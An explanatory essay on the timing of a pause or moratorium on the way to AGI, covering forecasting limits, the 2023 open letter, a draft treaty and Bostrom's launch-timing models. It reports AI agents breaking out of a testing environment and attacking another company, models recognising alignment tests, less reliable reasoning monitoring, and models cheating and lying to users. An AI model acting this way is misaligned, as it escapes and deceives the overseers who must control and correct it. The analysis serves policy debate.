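# When to stop or slow down on the way to AGI: the timing of the decision

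## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though sources set the threshold differently. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Superintelligence would be AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the people building these systems, and many who study them, fear that humans could lose control of AI at or near either level, and they have proposed that developers stop or slow down before that happens. People who agree with this proposal still disagree about when developers should do so.

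### What the decision covers

A company, a government or several states together can make the decision. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models of the day, can halt its own work overnight. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models because a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). A government can order every developer within its borders to halt. Several states acting together can cover most of the field, but they have to negotiate first.

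Whoever decides must also choose what to halt. Training is the computation that produces a model, internal use is the work a developer's own staff do with it, and deployment is its release to customers and the public. A halt on deployment alone would still allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own, more capable successor with little human involvement. A developer could train a stronger model and use it privately to build the next one. Some proposals would concentrate the halt in the final phase, which runs from the first system capable of AGI, or of automating AI research, to its full scale-up and wide deployment.

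A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without halting it. A pause is a temporary halt that people expect to end, while a moratorium is a halt that lasts until someone decides to lift it. A pause and a moratorium can look identical for months, but if the parties cannot agree on whether to resume, work restarts under a pause and stays halted under a moratorium.

A halt planned in advance also needs a trigger, which is the condition agreed beforehand that starts it, and an exit condition, which the parties must meet before they relax or end it. A developer might meet an exit condition with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. If several parties halt, they also need verification, meaning ways to confirm that the others are keeping the agreement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the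 company that makes the Claude models, adds the need for somebody to adjudicate.

### Two errors

If a stop comes too early, the dangers are still hypothetical to most of the people who would lose by it, so few developers join and few politicians or voters insist on it. Any developer that stops alone gives up its lead over the next one. The safety gain may also be small, because researchers have only weak models to study and may learn little from them about the faults of strong ones. Meanwhile, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding ideas for better algorithms. This accumulated stock, called an overhang, can allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

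A stop called too late fails because the danger is already present. A ban on new training runs does nothing about a model already working inside a company with wide access to its computers, or about stolen copies. If by then AI systems are doing most of the research and much of the monitoring, the people who order the halt may not know whether it has worked. In the worst case, they have already lost control and cannot enforce the order.

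Stopping too early is easier to undo than stopping too late. Developers can resume after a needless pause, though they will have lost time, money and perhaps their lead. A loss of control may be irreversible. This is a reason to err on the early side, but stopping too early also raises the risk of stopping too late if it uses up the willingness to stop again or gives the lead to a less careful rival. Much of the disagreement over timing is about how large that effect would be.

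### Why no date settles it

Governments have no reliable way to pick a year in advance for stopping or slowing down, because forecasters have not managed to predict AI capability even a few months ahead. The standard measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes guessing in mid-January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then came in at around 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the guess was much too conservative.

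The measurement itself is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to calibrate. In its January 2026 test suite, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Anthropic puts the recent pace at one doubling every four months. At that pace, the interval spans more than fourteen months of progress. On these figures, a developer with a rule to stop at a horizon of 24 hours might already have broken it, or might have had almost nine months left.

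Capability is also only a proxy for danger, which is even harder to measure. Researchers look for bad behaviour by putting models in situations that tempt them to misbehave, which works only if the model does not recognise the test. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 comparison of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model's behaviour follows human intentions) with 36 tests of capability. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the temptation looks planted. A model that behaves well in an alignment test may therefore be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Developers also read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method is becoming less reliable, according to Kahn.

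Even with good access to a developer's data, it can remain unclear whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

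A joint halt also takes time to arrange. One company can stop at once, but Anthropic expects that a lone pause would change who leads and accomplish much less than a joint one. A joint halt requires developers in several countries to accept the same conditions and check on one another, and Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

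If the parties need *T* months to bring a halt into effect, and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* in the meantime. With a year of preparation, it grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, and a little over threefold at the older pace of seven months. The trigger therefore has to sit well below the level that people fear, at a point where most of them see no danger yet. Guarding against stopping too late in this way raises the risk of stopping too early, unless the parties have done most of the preparation beforehand.

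### The open letter of March 2023

The first large public attempt to call a stop came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time on shared safety protocols. The request was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not seek to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

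More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, but the developers carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives could not halt because they were in a "race to the bottom". The letter had more effect on politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the US Congress among the events of those six months, though both also had other causes.

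The letter may have been an instance of the early error. Its record on support is mixed, since it drew many signatures and much debate but led to no pause. On safety, the case for calling it early is fairly strong. A year after the letter, by Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before almost all of the abilities that now cause alarm existed. The letter's defenders can answer that protocols and habits of cooperation formed then would be useful today, but nobody can check this because the pause was never tried.

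Later data also raise a doubt about the limit the organisers chose. They explained the request as a pause on training models *larger* than GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's models improved little in pretraining, the first stage of training, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer, so a limit on size alone would have allowed most of it.

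People inside the AI companies raised the question again in 2026. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Pachocki said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

### Why the question is pressing

AI has since taken on a good part of the work of building AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's output at Anthropic. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was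 using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI models can also handle longer tasks than before. Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

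The sevenfold figure is good evidence of faster pretraining at one company, but weak evidence about the cause. Ordinary human research could explain it without AI speeding up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so a backlog of that research may have produced results all at once. Other measures do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use additional output, which loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

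METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better source on the cause. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

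AI progress looks less dramatic on messier work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. People still choose the research directions, and full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But if a developer moves even somewhat faster than before, there is less calendar time between the first convincing warning and the point when it is too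 late to stop.

### Four views on timing

People who want to stop now argue that nobody knows how to control the systems being built and that every further step makes stopping harder. Others want to reach AGI quickly, while careful developers still have a lead, and then use that lead to pause before deployment, when they can study the system they need to make safe. A third group would prepare for a joint slowdown now, by deciding what should trigger it and developing ways to verify it, and would slow down when the danger warrants it. Opponents of any planned slowdown expect it to delay large benefits and help less careful rivals, and would rather deal with the risks as development continues.

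## The case for stopping now

People who want to halt development now argue that a halt takes a long time to arrange, that nobody can tell in advance how close the danger is, and that a mistake could be permanent. If they are right, work on a halt has to begin before the evidence of danger is clear. They need not believe that today's models are about to escape control. In practice, "now" means as soon as governments and developers can manage it, which could still be years away.

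### The argument against waiting

Many people who worry about AI favour pausing it eventually, but not yet. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, replied to them in a 2026 post. For each common reason to wait, she offers a contrary view and claims only that it is at least as likely to be true. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) extends her argument.

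Grace argues that a halt called at the last safe moment would come too late, because capabilities would keep growing while governments debated, drafted and negotiated it. She does not dispute that a later pause would give researchers better AI to help with safety research, which is one reason to wait.

How long it takes to arrange a halt depends on the kind of halt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. A government that can do this could probably also order its largest developers to stop training at short notice, though the June order only restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to work on new ones. A halt that includes China would have to be negotiated, which would take much longer. Grace's point is therefore a weak objection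 to an emergency stop in one country, but a fairly strong one to any plan to arrange a joint halt at the last minute.

Others would wait because they think the models are not dangerous yet. Grace replies that some models already seem dangerous to some degree, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and they are improving very fast. By the time people are confident that a model is dangerous, it is very late to start arranging a halt. This is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, since models can often recognise alignment tests, but it does not show that the right moment is now. Someone who accepts it could instead agree to stop when the evidence reaches a set point well short of certainty, and prepare for that.

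Some people are reluctant to pause for political reasons. They treat the willingness to pause as something they can use only once, or fear a backlash if they halt AI and nothing terrible was about to happen. Grace expects a first pause to make a second one easier, because it would set up the means to pause and show voters that institutions can steer the technology.

Dickens adds that international coordination, already difficult, would be harder still if we waited for human-level AI. By then AI would be doing more of the research, more businesses would depend on it, and opponents of a pause could use it to mass-produce persuasive material.

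Grace's post does not specify what would stop. "Pause now" could mean a cap on the size of training runs, a freeze on new data centres, a ban on releasing models or a ban on certain research. These would have very different effects. A ban on release alone might reduce safety, since outsiders would lose the chance to examine new models. Grace's defenders reply that the argument is conditional. They ask whether someone who would support a particular pause later has a good reason not to support it today.

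A single developer or country may have only a limited credit for pausing, despite Grace's doubts, because its pause can last only about as long as its lead over the next competitor. It therefore makes sense to ask when to use that credit. A broad international halt has no such built-in limit, so the case for stopping now is much stronger for a joint halt than for a lone one.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a joint halt. Written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, it contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join. The treaty aims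 to prevent superintelligence, but it would halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The treaty's main limit is on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Unlike a limit on model size, these caps also cover the later stages of training, but they do not cover gains from letting a finished model reason for longer.

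The caps are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore set the limit at a level of computation they do not expect to be dangerous, with some room for error.

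To enforce the caps, the treaty would give countries 120 days to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so anyone who stayed just under the limit to avoid inspection would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

A cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no inspector today, would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now. A single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. So the treaty would also ban research that advances general AI, while exempting uses such as self-driving cars and medical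 technology.

The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the weakest. The plan's drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept this ban because a limit on chips alone would fail. They believe a country could not easily hide a large project, but a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could still look for an entirely different route to AI.

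Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb facilities used to work toward superintelligence, including those in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They still prefer the treaty to a race to superintelligence.

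### How it would begin and how long it would last

The drafters admit that the political will for this treaty does not exist, and they sketch one way to build up to it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and begin research on verification. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections. The treaty would take effect and the halt would begin only after these steps. During the halt, countries would work on alignment and on problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. In the last stage they would build superintelligence safely.

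Scher and colleagues describe this sequence as hypothetical and give no dates for it. It also makes stopping now more similar to preparing for a slowdown, since most of the work before the halt is the same. Once the machinery for a halt is ready, the MIRI researchers would halt at once, while others would keep developing AI until a trigger showed that the danger had grown.

The treaty would have no end date, and the drafters expect the halt to last decades if necessary. The United States and China would both have to consent to looser limits, so the halt would continue if either refused. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it if it resumed the halted work. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, because nobody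 knows how hard alignment is. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later.

### Why the drafters would not pause later

Scher and colleagues note that no reliable method predicts when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so waiting to stop until just before that point depends on knowledge that nobody has. The alternative is to set conservative limits. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly observe that military planners will find AI capability harder to count than missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong.

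A late halt would also require governments to control more. If developers stop before they train a dangerous model, governments need to control only training. Once such a model exists, governments must also control its everyday use, which requires far more invasive monitoring. They must also control the use of any model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find algorithms efficient enough to get around the limits on chips. Meanwhile, chips keep spreading to more places, and governments may start to build secret data centres.

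The drafters' reasoning is sound, but they wrote in 2025 with that year's algorithms in mind. By the same reasoning, a treaty that leaves today's models in use may no longer be enough if those models already automate a substantial part of AI research. That would make stopping more urgent, but the draft would also need tighter controls than the drafters found acceptable.

Scher and colleagues also question the hope that a later, shorter pause could rely on AI to solve alignment. Early AGIs may not be good enough at the research, and while more capable ones might be, building them brings more of the danger the research is meant to remove. The plan also works only if the AI is inclined to help, or if people can get honest work out of one that is not. They concede that it might succeed with much more caution than the field now shows, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

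An early halt may come while AI systems still pose little risk. Rob Wiblin raised this objection to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause proposal when he interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He added that the models of 2023 were too weak to help with alignment research. Wiblin thinks the case for a pause is stronger for 2027 than it was for 2023, and may be stronger still for 2028.

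The MIRI treaty is open to the same criticism, since its caps would have blocked dozens of models that did no catastrophic harm. Its drafters accept this in exchange for a margin for error. Whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much warning there would be. Ord replied to Wiblin that the case might be stronger in 2028, "or maybe it's too late".

### The claim that any superintelligence would be fatal

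Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (as quoted by Scher and colleagues) and anything like today's understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. Many others who want a halt speak of a chance of disaster. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The MIRI treaty is also meant to appeal to people who are less certain of disaster, and its drafters argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify it.

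Yudkowsky and Soares are set apart by their premise that no one can build a safe superintelligence with present methods. Their argument starts with training, in which an automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Yudkowsky also thinks the hardest problems will appear only when the AI is already so capable that people cannot recover from a failure, so developers cannot learn to solve them by trial and error.

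If this is right, a careful developer is no safer than a reckless one. There is then little point in protecting a lead or saving a pause for a better moment, and work should resume only when people understand AI in a different way. If the risk is 10% and depends partly on how careful the developer is, these trade-offs matter again, because a few extra months of testing could affect the outcome, and so could who builds AGI first.

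Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current methods are unreliable and are a reason to doubt that they will work on something far more capable, but they do not establish the stronger claim that the methods cannot improve enough. Ord, who also wants a moratorium, told 80,000 Hours that today's gradual path looks somewhat safer than the one Yudkowsky described around 2000, in which a program rewrites itself into a superintelligence and no one can intervene. Humans can now watch the process and correct it, and models learn a great deal about human values from the books they are trained on.

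One can doubt the value of winning a race to AGI without being as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to AGI carries three dangers: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the AGI. If humanity loses control, the leading country gains nothing from its lead. They recommend that the United States work on safety and avoid provoking a race. This falls short of an immediate halt, but their argument weakens one of the main reasons against stopping, the fear of falling behind.

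### Who should have to prove what

Ord's case for a moratorium does not depend on AGI being close. He thinks an explosion in AI capability from self-improvement is unlikely, though credible, and his median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because it makes stopping the default, so people who want to resume development have to justify it. A pause suggests that everyone wants to reach superintelligence, only a little later, and it leaves critics to show why development should not resume. Ord compares a moratorium to a family's decision not to go skydiving. A child may later change everyone's mind with good evidence that it is safe, but the family won't go just because six months have passed.

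When he signed the 2023 open letter, he read it as a call for a halt until the world's safety efforts matched the stakes.

In this view, the burden of proof falls on developers because they are imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Ord credits Yoshua Bengio with the standard that he thinks should apply. Developers would have to meet the standards of evidence that society already applies to anyone who exposes large numbers of strangers to serious danger, but they would not have to prove that disaster is impossible. An engineer, for example, has to show that a bridge will stand before it opens.

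Ord uses a calculation to show how demanding the ordinary standard would be. If a developer is 99% sure that superintelligence will not cause extinction, the remaining 1% amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, which he notes is more than the Second World War caused. He told 80,000 Hours that the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had signed principles calling for planning in proportion to such risks. In 2023, he says, the companies' alignment teams had about ten people each.

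Ord wants developers to show that superintelligence would be legitimate as well as safe. He thinks it would lack legitimacy if most people in the world opposed it or had never considered it, and suggests the support of at least half of humanity as a rough test. A public statement from October 2025, signed by Ord and tens of thousands of others, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The British peer Lord Hunt cited the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, where he urged the United Kingdom to lead an international effort to pause work on the most advanced models.

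The principle is persuasive but hard to apply. A drug company can meet the usual standard by testing a drug on a few volunteers and then on more, while a developer cannot test a superintelligence without first building one. Critics also say that nuclear regulators are blamed for accidents but not for delays, and so have little reason to approve anything. A burden of proof that no one can meet would turn a moratorium into a permanent ban. The calculation of expected deaths counts only the danger of going ahead. A full comparison would also include the people whom advanced medicine might have saved and the chance that a less careful developer carries on in secret. These objections are mostly about how high the standard should be, and they do not justify letting developers proceed without meeting any standard.

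Ord's moratorium would also begin later than the MIRI treaty. He would allow some further progress, perhaps as far as AGI, but rule out systems that far surpass humans at everything. He says he does not know where to draw the line. His suggestions include a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may grow each year, and a cap on the computation that companies use to automate their own research. He would have countries agree first that they do not want to build the systems he rules out, and then settle how much progress to allow. But he shares Grace's worry about how long it takes to stop, and says people may need to call today for a moratorium that has to start in a year.

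### A bill in the US Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

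A ban that applies only to superintelligence may come too late, while one that covers its precursors is likely to catch some systems that are useful and fairly safe. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not affect most uses of AI, but Ord told 80,000 Hours that such a rule would be hard to enforce. Developers already use AI throughout their research, and a law would have to specify which of those uses count as recursive self-improvement.

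## The case for reaching AGI quickly and pausing before deployment

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity cannot stay safe by waiting, unlike the family in Ord's skydiving comparison, who can remain on the ground. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine changes radically, nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but will die if the wait is too long.

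Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, still thinks it could. In this working paper he asks how much of that risk people should accept, and when, for the sake of longer and better lives. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people alive today but not of people who might be born later. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which counts both, for future work. He draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. He treats the launch as a single event, although he expects deployment to be more gradual.

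### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years.

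If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer. It also assumes that every survivor gets the new medicine, that 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40, and that extinction is no worse than the deaths of 8 billion individuals. Bostrom has told critics that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be misleading. He also seems unsure how strongly to state the broader conclusion. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that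 people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong he calls it only "plausible".

### How long to wait

The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People die at a constant yearly rate, *m*₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, so a launch after *t* years carries a risk of

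*P*(*t*) = *p*₀ · e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

The expected remaining years of life are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best launch date, compare what a little more waiting gains with what it costs. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe at a rate of *rP* per year. Meanwhile people die at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. The time they spend waiting is also time lived, which gives back a small amount, *m*₁. The gain and the cost are equal when

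*rP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁, or *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. Starting from *p*₀, that takes

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or no time at all if the result is negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, each year of waiting at first removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk but does as much harm as adding 1.9 points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months. If research cuts the remaining risk by only 5% a year, waiting removes 1.0 point a year and does the same harm, so it is best to launch immediately.

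| Yearly cut in risk (*g*) | Risk low enough to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. When research is very fast, the risk falls to the launch level within a year or two. When research is very slow, a year of waiting saves fewer people than die during it. At moderate rates, waiting saves more people than die in the meantime, but the risk takes many years to fall far enough to launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when research cuts the risk by 7 or 8% a year. If research cuts the risk by less than about 2.3% a year, the formula gives an immediate launch, despite the 50% chance of extinction.

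The starting risk affects how long people wait, but if they wait at all, it doesn't affect the risk at which they launch. The launch risk depends on the speed of safety research, which nobody knows how to measure. Under this model, someone who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless should accept a higher risk than someone who thinks it is going well, unless the danger is so close to certain that it is best never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that last view.

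In the model, the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls, so the launch eventually goes ahead. One reader on LessWrong mistakenly objected that the model would postpone the launch forever, because next year's population would have the same life expectancy and therefore the same reason to wait. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement, but he attributes it to psychology and politics, since people who are comfortable today may always prefer to take the risk later.

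A more serious problem is that the model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly when most of them come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population, so the model overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three. With the actual rate in the formula, the eight-month wait in the example above becomes about eleven years. A full calculation would give a somewhat shorter wait, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, and a defender of the model could also add the risk of war or pandemics. Even so, the case for hurrying is much weaker than the published figures suggest, even if only existing people count.

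### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements. One is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as about 33 years today, and the 40 years without one count as about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

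A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. Once the future looks good enough, the chance of reaching it matters most, and waiting can raise that chance. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, no quality of life, however high, would justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. A large improvement in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

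The third refinement is risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that might double the years they have left. He therefore gives each extra year less value than the one before, using the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life. He takes *γ* = 0.26 from research in health economics.

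The table shows the effect of adding these refinements one after another when research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

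Even in the last version, launch occurs at a risk of about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second. Its risk aversion is mild. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the value of their remaining life, a gamble that many people would surely also refuse.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. The view that a life is complete at about 70 would favour a longer wait, but he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with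 the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

### Pausing once the system exists

Unlike the models so far, Bostrom's two-phase model doesn't assume that somebody could launch AGI today. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of Phase 2, because researchers will have the real system. They can test it under controlled conditions, work on its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again as the easiest problems run out.

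He turns this into a schedule in which research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5 or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Together, the first two stages cut the risk by nearly half.

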